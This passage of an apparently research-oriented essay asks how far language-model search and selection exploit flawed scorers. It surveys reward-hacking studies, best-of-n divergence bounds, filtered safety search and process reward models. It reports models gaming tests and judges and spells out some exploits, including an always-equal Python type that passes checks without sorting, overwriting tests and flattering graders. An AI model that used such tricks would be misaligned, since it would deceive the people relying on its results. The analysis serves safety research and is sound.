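Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* reaches a related conclusion with a different argument. It discusses language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to pursue a goal on their own. Such an agent keeps files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, goals, plans and observations. In Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023, every agent starts with a written backstory. The program records what the agent observes, and the language model rates the importance of each memory. The program feeds the important ones back to the model, which writes a plan for the next day. One agent, whose goal was to run in a local election, spent the day persuading the other residents to vote for him.

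Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with reinforcement learning, where a designer has to turn the goal into a number. Their main example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark wrote about in 2016. A human player sees immediately that the point is to race around the track. The AI system earned points for hitting targets along the route, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. In another example, researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it.

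With a language agent, the designer could simply write "Try to win the race". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an agent with this goal would have no reason to circle in the lagoon. They also expect a model such as GPT-4, the state of the art when they wrote, to recognize that flipping a brick isn't stacking it.

They also apply the argument to means and ends. In one experiment, systems that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when there were more keys than chests. An agent whose goal is a sentence about opening chests can work out that the spare keys are useless. Since its plans are also sentences, people can read them and intervene.

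The argument is persuasive for an agent that writes one plan and carries it out, because nothing in that process maximizes a number. Search does, because it keeps the candidate with the highest score. Suppose a developer asks a model for a hundred programs that steer the CoastRunners boat to win the race, runs them all and keeps the one with the most points, which the game awards for hitting targets. Nearly all of them race. But if each has a 1% chance of missing a turn and ending up circling in the lagoon, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. That program may well score highest and be kept, even though the model interpreted the goal correctly every time.

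Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do suggest checks, though much lighter ones than this. A model like GPT-4 could grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and a failing grade would stop the agent and start an investigation. They also mention running perhaps ten copies of the model and acting only if all of them produce the same plan. Neither check rewards an agent for finding a plan that barely passes. But if a developer had the agent rewrite its plan until it got a good grade, that would be a search, with the grading model as its scorer.

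A language model's common sense may have limits. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite a case in which InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, explained how to steal without getting caught. A reader of the forum version of their paper asked what would happen as the world changed and the model's training data became less relevant, and pointed out that the paper did not discuss attacks on the underlying model.

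In the journal draft, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an extreme case of an unfamiliar situation. An agent in charge of a submarine is mining the seabed, out of contact with people, when it finds an unknown, intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They concede "a real danger" that the agent would keep mining, but reply that a person might do the same and that the agent's reasons would probably still be readable. This may be a fair answer to whether language agents are safer than people, but it is less reassuring for a forecast about search. Evolutionary program search is often used to look for results that nobody has found before, and there the prior has less human practice to draw on.

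### A few samples and heavy search

The prior gives the most protection when a search draws only a few complete outputs and picks one. A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so unless the developer discards unlikely tokens, every exploit that fits in the output has some chance of being drawn. If that chance is one in a million, five draws will almost never include the exploit, but a million draws probably will.

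Some researchers in the debate therefore described the prior as a safety margin. If getting an exploit out of the model requires a certain amount of selection, a search that selects less than that is probably safe. But nobody knows the margin for a new task in advance. If the model produces an exploit once in a million samples, measuring that rate by ordinary sampling takes millions of samples, and a developer must also recognize the exploit when it appears.

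Beam search can use up the margin faster because it selects after every step. When it keeps four of sixteen candidates, as in the earlier example, one selection can multiply a partial solution's share by up to four, and ten selections can multiply it by up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Real increases will usually be smaller, because the scorer would have to score that solution highly in every round to reach the limit.

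Evolutionary program search also changes the prompt, which changes the model's output probabilities. An exploit that was rare given the original task can become likely once the prompt contains a high-scoring example of it. Later outputs are then close to what the model would write given that prompt, but far from what it would have written given the task alone.

### Predictions and possible refutations

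If the prior keeps search near intended solutions, exploits should be rare when the task is clearly described and the model can solve it as intended. Their rate should also change with the instructions and the model, even if the scorer and budget stay the same. Under the strict carry-over view, the rate should not change. A direct test would run random mutation and a language model against the same flawed scorer, then repeat the language-model runs with clearer or vaguer task descriptions.

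The exploits that do occur should be readable and resemble shortcuts that human programmers sometimes take. A model might copy an expected answer out of a test file or handle one awkward input as a special case. It should seldom produce anything like Ofria's digital organisms, which passed their test by performing certain tasks only some of the time.

The view would be refuted if exploits were frequent in small samples on clear tasks that the model can do without them, or if best-of-n with a few dozen draws regularly returned gibberish that scores well. If exploits appeared only after thousands of draws or many rounds of feedback, the argument about light filtering would still hold but would be less useful in practice. Gibberish from a search that ignores the model's probabilities would not be evidence for or against the view, because the prior had no part in producing it.

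Some of the results described earlier fit these predictions. Gabor and colleagues found that coding agents rarely hardcoded answers on well-posed problems, but did so much more often on problems with faulty or overly strict tests. When an agent can't pass the tests legitimately, most of the passing programs it could write are exploits, so we would expect a higher rate there if the conditioning argument is right. The misleading comments in ACES were written in plain English, which also fits the predictions.

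This view fits heavier searches less well. The prompts that Rainbow Teaming found after many rounds of selection were strange rather than close to human practice. In the circle-packing search, the checking agent flagged only programs from the stronger model. The view predicts that the choice of model matters, but not that the stronger model would produce more exploits.

Staying close to what people write also doesn't guarantee staying close to the intended solution. People write programs that return stored answers and essays that flatter the grader, so a model can produce exploits like these without moving far from its prior.

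## The view that pretraining supplies exploits of its own

On a third view, the pretrained prior pulls search towards intended solutions but also makes some exploits easy to reach, including ones that random mutation would hardly ever find. If so, the record from earlier systems would correctly show that search finds flaws in scorers, but it would be a poor guide to which flaws language-model search finds.

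### Reading about cheating

Human text contains a lot of advice on beating systems. Tax guides explain loopholes, programmers complain about colleagues who delete failing tests, and collections of exploits from evolution experiments are public. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested whether text about reward hacking (scoring well through exploits) changes a model's behaviour even when it contains no worked examples. They generated two large sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's language model, one portraying it as prone to reward hacking and the other saying that it never did this. They then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other.

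The largest model originally hacked in 4.7% of test tasks. Training on the first set of documents raised that rate to 9.1%, while training on the second set instead lowered it to 3.5%. For Haiku, a smaller model, the rate was 4.1% originally, 7.2% with the first set and 2.9% with the second. However, one large model showed no rise and the smallest showed no fall. The document sets were also very large, at roughly 150 million and 92 million tokens, and some of the "hacks" were as mild as using pretentious language. Still, this is direct evidence that training on text about exploits can change how often a model uses them.

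### Several changes at once

Some exploits work only when several parts are in place. Suppose a test checks whether a program's output equals the expected sorted list. Python lets programmers define what "equal" means for a new type of object, so a program can pass without sorting anything by defining a type that counts as equal to everything and returning an object of that type.

Mutation would have to define a type, make its equality check always return true, and return an object of that type. None of these steps raises the score without the others. If a random change supplies each part with probability 1 in 1,000, all three appear together about once in a billion tries. If each part earned some credit, mutation could accumulate them one at a time in a few thousand tries. Unused code sometimes survives by chance, so a real run might do better than one in a billion. A language model, however,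 can write all three parts in a single sample.

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) measured this difference in *Evolution through Large Models*, using repairs instead of exploits. They put up to five bugs in a short program that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They then tested whether random mutation and a small language model trained on human code edits could each fix the program in a single step. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and in 100,000 attempts it never fixed all five, which the language model did.

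The same ability should also let a language model make linked changes that cheat. The model may rarely trigger Feldt's overflow, but it can write an exploit whose parts are useless on their own.

### Working out what the scorer checks

A search that uses random mutation receives only a score, while a language model can also use the task description, error messages and earlier attempts to guess what the scorer checks.

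In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked this ability while training coding models by reinforcement learning. The reward came from an incomplete test suite that the models never saw, and the equality trick was one of three ways to exploit it. At intervals, the researchers showed each model a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the full ones. They asked the model whether each program was correct, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass without doing the task.

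In a model with 14 billion parameters, good answers to the first question became common after about 27 training steps, to the second after 47 and to the third after 103. The model began to exploit the scorer frequently only at step 164. It gave good answers to all three questions for about 15% of the programs at the start of training and 78% by the end. Pretraining therefore supplied part of the ability to reason about a scorer's gaps, but most of it came from training against a flawed scorer.

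### Predictions that separate the three views

If pretraining supplies exploits, people should be able to read them and see why they work. Readable exploits would count against strict carry-over, under which a language model should also find exploits like the vibrating robots and numerical accidents that earlier systems found. They wouldn't count against the view that pretraining keeps search near intended solutions, because that view also predicts readable exploits.

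The exploits should also depend on what the prompt says about the scorer, even when the scorer itself stays the same. If the prompt says that a judge will grade the answer, the model should tailor its answer to the judge, and if it mentions a test file, the model should target the tests. Random mutation doesn't use the prompt, so changing the prompt should not change its exploits.

Finally, if this view is right, exploits should be more common in more capable models, which know more tricks and can combine more parts, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters had exploit rates of 8%, 48% and 65% after equal training. But *SpecBench* (2026) found that coding agents with stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible tests and the real quality of their programs. Gabor and colleagues also found less reward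 hacking in the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9% for two closely related DeepSeek models that differ in their later training, and does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

These results may be compatible, because a stronger model is better at honest work as well as at cheating. Suppose a weak model writes an exploit with probability 0.001 and a strong one with probability 0.004. On a task that the weak model solves honestly 5% of the time and the strong one 80%, the share of passing programs that are exploits falls from about 2% to 0.5%. On a task that neither can solve, the chance that a hundred sampled programs include an exploit rises from about 10% to 33%. The prediction should therefore apply mainly to tasks that a model can barely solve or can't solve at all. In *Coding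 or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight models on twenty coding tasks, more of the models did tend to attempt exploits on the harder tasks.

### Prompts that spell out the exploit

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran an evolutionary search over written instructions. One language model, the executor, did the tasks, and its weights stayed fixed. A second, more capable model, the optimizer, read ten of the executor's attempts with their scores and rewrote the instructions. The search kept a rewrite only if it raised the average score on those ten tasks. The optimizers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

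Each of the three tasks had a flawed scorer:

- In a multiple-choice quiz, half the questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the scorer rewarded that answer.
- In conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs, the scorer rewarded agreement if the user trusted AI and honest pushback if the user was sceptical.
- In a word game, the executor had to link two words through common phrases and then criticize its own answer. A judge read the criticism too, so honest criticism could lower the score.

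The best instructions for each task and type of hint made the executor hack in 92% to 100% of the cases where it could. These instructions described the exploit openly. When the hint was a black square beside one option, the instructions were to choose that option regardless of the facts. The executor then scored 0.89, but only 0.39 when the researchers counted correct answers. For the word game, the instructions were to call every link valid and never "express doubt about your own answer".

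In the word game, deleting the parts that described the exploit reduced the average hacking rate from 47% to 25%. The experiment's design made these descriptions readable, though, because the optimizer could only write ordinary prose and the researchers chose exploits simple enough for the executor to carry out without reasoning through them. Models that learned the word-game exploit by reinforcement learning almost never mentioned it in their reasoning.

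A few prompts led to an exploit without describing it. In an earlier version of the word game, some required the executor never to use a weak link and always to finish in three words. The executor usually wrote a three-word chain with a weak link and didn't mention the weakness. Selection had kept a combination of instructions that happened to work, much as it did in the old evolutionary systems.

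The study is weaker evidence about what models do unasked. All the best prompts came from runs in which the researchers told the optimizer to include reward-hacking strategies. For most of these prompts, including the one for the word game, the researchers also showed the optimizer answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning to score well. With plain instructions, the search still found the quiz exploits readily. For the delusional users and the word game, only one of the nine runs with plain instructions per task produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60%.

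### Loopholes in laws and contracts

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits in written rules in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They reconstructed 32 real rule systems, such as drug patent law, as they stood before certain known loopholes were closed. They added 20 invented systems with planted loopholes, and 20 versions of these set in fictional worlds. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and a list of what earned points, then wrote a plan to score as highly as possible. The prompt did not ask for loopholes. A second model, acting as a simulator, translated each plan into actions and calculated the score.

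Each method could generate 60 plans per rule system. Best-of-n drew them all from the unchanged model. Iterative prompting added a rule to the prompt to close each loophole the model had used. Evolutionary prompting had a language model combine and rewrite high-scoring plans. Reinforcement learning also added rules, but it updated the model's weights between rounds. The table gives, for each method, the percentage of known loopholes that at least one of its plans used.

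| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that reinforcement learning did best on the real rules, but the first row matters more for a forecast about search. Sixty draws from a model with fixed weights found over half of the real loopholes, and they found more in the fictional worlds than reinforcement learning did. Ordinary sampling could evidently have found much of what training discovered.

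The real loopholes are public knowledge, so the model may have memorized some of them. That would still support the view that human text supplies exploits. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the fictional worlds, which lack the familiar institutions. But a language model wrote most of the invented rules those worlds are based on, and the loopholes in them may be of a kind that language models find easily. The Qwen model had also received instruction training, so the figures don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

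One plan from the reinforcement learning runs shows that a readable exploit can have many parts. The task was to reach a destination by air as cheaply as possible. The plan was to book a cheaper ticket to a city further on and leave the plane at the stopover. The traveller would bring only hand luggage, since the airline would send checked bags to the final stop, and would keep frequent-flyer accounts off the booking to avoid penalties. The plan matched nine of the ten loopholes on the researchers' list.

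The model could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, so its plans seem to exploit the rules it had read rather than quirks of the simulator, as the third view predicts. But having a language model propose plans evidently does not keep every search realistic. On the real rules, a judge rated the feasibility of plans from evolutionary prompting at 1.9 out of 4, compared with 2.8 for those from reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the lower rating to invented institutional details.

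### Knowing an exploit and using it

A model that can describe a loophole may still hardly ever use it unasked. Biddulph and Carroll found their optimizers "reluctant to suggest reward hacking", probably because of their safety training. Hu and colleagues gave a version of Haiku simple coding problems along with the grading code, whose comments pointed out a flaw in it. The model tried to overwrite the test in only 0.02% of cases. The figure was 0.09% after training on documents about reward hacking, and more realistic further training brought it down to about zero. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly finds that experiments have already shown models can hack rewards, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions.

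Beigi and colleagues examined separately whether models could explain exploits and whether they used them. Of the instruction-tuned models they compared, Llama 3 8B was the best at explaining exploits but used them least. In another experiment, they took a model that was already exploiting a scorer with incomplete tests and switched it to the complete test suite. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while its ability to explain exploits hardly changed. When they restored the incomplete tests, the model was exploiting them frequently again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

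This reply works well for a model that answers once. It is weaker under search when an exploit can outscore honest work or the model has no honest solution, because repeated sampling makes rare exploit attempts more likely to appear. Even if only 0.02% of draws contain an attempt, the chance of at least one in a thousand draws is 18%.

The prompt can also change the rate. When Liu and colleagues asked their model outright to hack the rule systems and find a loophole, it often refused, especially when the rules resembled those of real institutions. When the prompt only asked for a high score, the model almost never refused, and many of its plans used loopholes. This is the reverse of the usual worry, that a model will describe a loophole when asked but not use one otherwise. Evolutionary program search also asks for a higher score, usually without mentioning exploits. To estimate how likely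 an exploit is in such a search, a developer would have to sample the model with the search's own prompts, because its answers to direct questions could be misleading in either direction.

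## How far selection can move outputs from the model's prior

How well a pretrained prior protects a search from rare exploits depends on how much selection a realistic budget allows. For best-of-n, we know fairly exactly how far selection can move outputs from the prior. Searches that select after every step can move them much further on the same budget, and nobody has a comparable limit for searches that feed their best outputs back into the prompt.

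### The limit for best-of-n

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most n. If a model writes an exploit once in 10,000 answers, best-of-100 returns it at most once in 100 runs. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap.

The KL divergence from the model's own distribution, which averages over all outputs, also has a limit:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive this expression by ranking the model's possible outputs by score and giving each a percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, so its density is 1. All n draws land below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and KL divergence is the average of this logarithm under the new density. The average of ln u is −1/n, and substituting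 it gives the expression above.

Selection among n draws can move outputs at most 3.6 nats from the model's prior when n = 100 and 8.2 nats when n = 10,000. Drawing a hundred times more samples raises the limit by only 4.6 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many researchers had treated it as exact. Suppose a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer prefers 1. Even if the search made enough draws to make 1 certain, the divergence would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence is close to the bound for long texts, because a model hardly ever writes the same one twice, but it can be well below the bound for short factual answers.

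Another of their examples has five possible outputs. The one with the highest score has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence soon levels off as n grows, because a few draws are enough to find the best of the common outputs. It rises again only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear. If the rare output were an exploit, a developer who tested this search with a hundred draws would probably not see it.

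### The chance of drawing an exploit

Let p be the exploit's propensity and f the chance that the scorer accepts it. The product pf is the exposure of a single draw. If the draws are independent, the chance that n of them include at least one accepted exploit is

1 − (1 − pf)ⁿ

With p = 1/10,000 and f = 0.6, the probability is about 0.6% for n = 100 and 45% for n = 10,000. Both budgets are realistic, so the same prior can protect one search well and another poorly.

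An average propensity can mislead when propensity varies across tasks. If the model writes the exploit once in 10,000 answers on every task, 10,000 draws per task produce an accepted exploit on 45% of tasks. If it instead writes the exploit once in 100 answers on 1% of tasks and never on the others, the average propensity is the same, but 10,000 draws per task produce an accepted exploit on only 1% of tasks. On those tasks, 100 draws are enough for a 45% chance of an accepted exploit.

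### Beating the honest candidates

An exploit that the search samples is selected only if it beats the other candidates. With a graded scorer, it has to outscore the best candidate that doesn't use an exploit, and that candidate's score also tends to rise with the number of samples, n.

Suppose that honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that every accepted exploit scores 3.5. The chance that no honest candidate outscores the exploit is about 98% among 100 honest candidates and about 10% among 10,000. A search with 10,000 draws has a 45% chance of finding the exploit but only about a 4% chance of returning it. With 100,000 draws, the search almost certainly finds both the exploit and an honest candidate that scores higher, so it returns the honest one. A larger budget can therefore make a search less likely to return a modestly overrated exploit.

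The outcome is different if exploits produce the most extreme scores. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a search that discards answers a safety model classifies as unsafe, then returns the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. Some unsafe answers get past the filter. If extremely high rewards are sufficiently more common among these than among safe answers, the chance of returning an unsafe answer approaches 1 as the number of sampled answers grows. This can happen even if the filter rarely makes mistakes and both models are accurate on average.

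In a toy simulation, 39% of draws were safe, 1% were unsafe but passed the filter, and the filter caught the other 60%. The unsafe answers were worse, but the reward model's errors on them had five times the standard deviation of its errors on safe answers. The unsafe share of the answers that the search returned rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192.

Wachi and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their experiment with a real model. They drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful requests, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and ranked them with the Beaver reward model. A separate classifier judged which answers were really unsafe. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. When they replaced Beaver with the Skywork reward model but kept the same answers, filter and labels, the share fell to 6.8%.

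Beaver and Skywork differed because they ranked the answers that passed the filter differently. With 256 draws, only unsafe answers passed in 1.6% of cases, regardless of the reward model. In a further 11.7% of cases under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork, safe answers also passed, but an unsafe one outscored them all. A forecast based only on the chance of drawing an unsafe answer would have missed this difference.

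### Selecting after every step

Best-of-n selects once, while blockwise best-of-n selects at each step. The model writes several versions of the next step, the search keeps the highest-scoring version, and the model continues from there. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps, so the divergence adds up from step to step. Beirami and colleagues proved that the total divergence is at most the best-of-n limit multiplied by the average number of steps.

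Keeping the best of four versions of each step can move the output at most 0.64 nats from the model's prior per step, or about 25 nats over 40 steps. Best-of-n reaches that limit only near n = 3 × 10¹¹. The stepwise search writes 160 steps, as much text as four complete answers. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which uses this method, reports that it runs at a similar speed to best-of-n with the same number of candidates.

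*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives limits for a real system that selected after every 16 tokens. These limits imply about 15 selections per answer. The table compares some of these searches.

| Search | Text generated, in complete answers | Limit in nats | Best-of-n with the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 complete answers | 100 | 3.6 | 100 |
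| Best of 10,000 complete answers | 10,000 | 8.2 | 10,000 |
| Best of 4 after every 16 tokens | 4 | 9.4 | about 34,000 |
| Best of 4 at each of 40 steps | 4 | 25 | about 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Best of 16 after every 16 tokens | 16 | 27.7 | about 3 × 10¹² |

The stepwise figures are upper bounds for greedy selection, which keeps one continuation at each step and discards the others. The actual divergence is smaller when the model has few continuations to choose from. For example, if each of 40 steps has two equally likely continuations and the scorer always scores the same one higher, keeping the best of four samples per step gives a divergence of about 18 nats. A step adds nothing if the previous line of a calculation determines it. The bounds don't directly cover beam search or tree search, which keep several branches.

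Stepwise selection makes good solutions easier to find too. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simple case in which an answer's reward is the sum of its parts' rewards. The number of draws needed to find a very good answer grows exponentially with its length if the search selects whole answers, but not if it selects part by part.

Suppose an answer has 20 steps, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the scorer rates good steps higher. Without selection, about one answer in a million has 20 good steps. A search that samples four candidates for each step and keeps the highest-scoring one produces such an answer 28% of the time. If the scorer instead rates bad steps higher, the same search produces an answer made entirely of bad steps just as often.

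Stepwise search works only if each step raises the score. The equality trick described earlier earns no partial credit, so a scorer that rates each part on its merits does not help stepwise search find it. A scorer that overrates fluent but wrong steps is more dangerous, because selection can favour the error at every step.

### Feeding winners back to the proposer

Suppose an evolutionary program search generates ten new programs each round and uses the best one as the example in the next prompt. Each selection can add at most 1.4 nats of distance from a run of the same length that picks its examples at random, so a hundred rounds can add at most 140 nats. The distance from what the model would write given only the original task could be larger, because the examples also change the output.

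Suppose an exploit has two parts, each of which raises the score on its own. The model includes a given part in one program in a thousand, and both in one in a million. Independent sampling needs about a million draws to find the complete exploit. With feedback, about a thousand draws produce the first part, which then goes into the prompt. If the model then adds the second part to one in 50 programs, another 50 or so draws will usually be enough.

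Feedback over many rounds can make a model's propensity to exploit much higher on the hundredth prompt than a measurement on the first would suggest. The size of this increase is uncertain. Wachi and colleagues suggest that searches with feedback may amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but their theory and experiments cover only independent draws. The same feedback also helps a search improve honest programs, so long runs won't necessarily end in an exploit.

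### When more draws make answers worse

Output quality can keep improving even as a search moves far from the prior. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways true quality can change with n when the scorer is imperfect: it keeps rising, keeps falling, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They call a rise followed by a fall reward hacking. Under their theorem, quality has at most one turning point.

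The theorem as stated covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. It holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, but a scorer can make errors at several score levels, so quality can change direction more than once. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are mediocre, with a quality of 0.5. Another 9% score higher because they sound good, but are worthless. Almost 1% score higher still and are excellent, and one answer in 10,000 is a worthless exploit that scores highest of all. The average quality of the highest-scoring answer is 0.46 with one draw, 0.27 with 10, 0.94 with 500 and almost zero with 100,000. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the excellent answers, and one who tested up to 500 draws would have no warning of the later collapse.

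Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall through coverage, which measures how easily the model produces good answers. If the aim is simply a correct answer and the model gets the task right 5% of the time, the coverage coefficient C is 1/0.05, or 20. A lower number is better. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary outputs. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the gap between best-of-n and the ideal is at most

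C/n + √(nε²)

The first term shrinks with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because a larger sample also contains more of the rare outputs on which the scorer may be badly wrong. The value of n that balances them is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). The best n is about 4.6 times larger if either the typical error falls to a tenth or correct answers are ten times rarer.

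In this analysis, a scorer's accuracy on ordinary outputs is weak evidence that selecting by its scores is safe. A scorer with a mean squared error of 0.0001 could rate every output correctly except for one in 10,000, a worthless exploit that it scores as 1 instead of 0. Best-of-10,000 sampling draws that exploit at least once 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues also proved that some cases are this bad, with losses that grow in proportion to √n.

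Their experiments show how much the scorer matters. They drew 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school math problems. The table shows how much accuracy changed from the model's ordinary level when each of four reward models chose the answer, along with the results of a more cautious selection method.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Cautious selection |
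|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Every row had the same number of draws and the same limit on divergence, about 8 nats. Selection with the weakest reward model made the answers worse than no selection, while selection with the strongest improved them substantially. These reward models had learned to predict which answers people prefer, so the results may not apply to test suites, which fail in other ways.

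### Ways to limit selection

One remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). A large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 ignores the scores. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging and introduce an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best λ or n from a sample of answers with known true quality. In one test, they used 60,000 summaries of a single text and made the score misleading for the top 5%. With about 50 or more draws, the tuned soft version returned summaries about 10% better than those from best-of-n.

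They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores stood in for true quality, and selected among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning λ kept quality at its peak in cases where it rose and then fell. When the small model's scores were misleading throughout, the best choice was to ignore them. But tuning can only account for exploits that appear in the calibration sample, and a sample of 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of containing an exploit that the model writes once in 10,000.

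The cautious method in the table above, which Huang and colleagues call inference-time pessimism, limits how much selection can favour any output. It accepts each answer with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold, and a setting β controls how strongly the scores count. No output's probability can rise by a factor of more than roughly the range of possible scores divided by β, however many answers the search draws. This guarantees a minimum quality that further draws don't lower. The method also gives up some of the benefit of a good scorer. With the two better reward models it did slightly worse than best-of-n, though the differences were within the margin of error.

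Wachi and colleagues tested a similar limit in their filtered search. With the Beaver reward model, the limit kept the share of unsafe answers closer to that of a random choice among the answers that passed the filter. With the Skywork reward model, limited selection returned unsafe answers in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection. Limiting selection also limits the benefit when the reward model ranks safe answers higher, and it can't remove unsafe answers that passed the filter.

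Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the method of Huang and colleagues is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers equally. They instead trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. When the network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unlike its training answers, and the search subtracts a penalty from the answer's score.

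The test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model. On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 draws. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 draws. In one case, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place.

The drop was far larger on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% with 512 draws, or to 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer gave 22.1%, even though the network had learned what was ordinary only from GSM8K problems. This suggests that the prior is a useful guide, at least where the reward model is poor.

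A penalty on unusual answers won't stop exploits that look ordinary, such as an answer that flatters a judge. The penalty could also hinder evolutionary program search, where an unusual program may be the discovery the developer wants.

### Why distance does not rank vulnerability

A search that stays closer to the prior can be less safe than one that moves further away, as Wahi shows with a small example. A model produces three outputs with equal probability. All are worthless, but the scorer gives the second a 1 and the others 0, so it overrates the model's average output by 0.33. One change to the model raises the probability of the first output to 0.7 and lowers the others to 0.15 each. This moves the distribution 0.28 nats and reduces the overestimate to 0.15. Another change raises the probability of the second output to 0.4 and lowers the third to match. This moves the distribution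 only 0.013 nats but increases the overestimate to 0.40.

Distance from the prior limits how much harm selection can do, but the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. Wahi shows that if the scorer's errors lie within a range of width M, moving d nats from the prior changes the average overestimate by at most M√(d/2). At 2 nats this bound equals M, which is already the largest possible change, so it is uninformative from there on. Best-of-n can reach 2 nats with about 20 draws. In the BigBench-Hard results, accuracy fell by nine-tenths from its peak even though 512 draws can move the output at most 5.2 nats, a moderate distance.

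The n-fold cap is more useful, provided the developer knows how often the model writes the exploit. If the model writes it once in ten million samples, best-of-100 returns it in at most one in 100,000 runs, whatever the scorer's flaws. If the rate is one in 50, the cap gives no protection, and a hundred samples will include the exploit 87% of the time.

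## Process reward models under beam search and tree search

A language model's prior does little to stop a search from exploiting a scorer that overrates text the model often writes. Process reward models (PRMs) are a good test case because they grade ordinary mathematical prose and several groups have run extensive searches to maximize PRM scores.

In 2024, Snell and colleagues ran the best-known test. They gave Google's PaLM 2-S* language model 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. For each problem they generated between 4 and 256 solutions, using best-of-n, beam search or lookahead search.

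Their first PRM failed before they tried any stepwise search. They had trained it on PRM800k, a public set of human ratings of reasoning steps, and found it easy to exploit even with best-of-n. They suspected a mismatch between the solutions in PRM800k, which GPT-4 had written, and the ones the PRM had to grade, which PaLM 2 wrote. Because best-of-n only chooses among ordinary samples, ordinary sampling must have readily produced solutions that the PRM scored too highly.

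They then trained a new PRM on PaLM 2's own solutions. From each step, the model completed the solution 16 times, and the share of completions that reached the right answer became that step's target score. With this PRM, beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse than best-of-n. Lookahead search generally did worst.

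### High scores for filler

Snell and colleagues attribute the decline to exploitation of the PRM. Some of the solutions they found end in repetitive steps that add almost nothing, and others are only one or two steps long. In one example, the model converts between made-up units called daps, yaps and baps. After reaching the answer, 40 daps, it adds "And we're done!", "And that is our final answer" and several empty lines. The PRM gives most of these lines a score of about 0.9.

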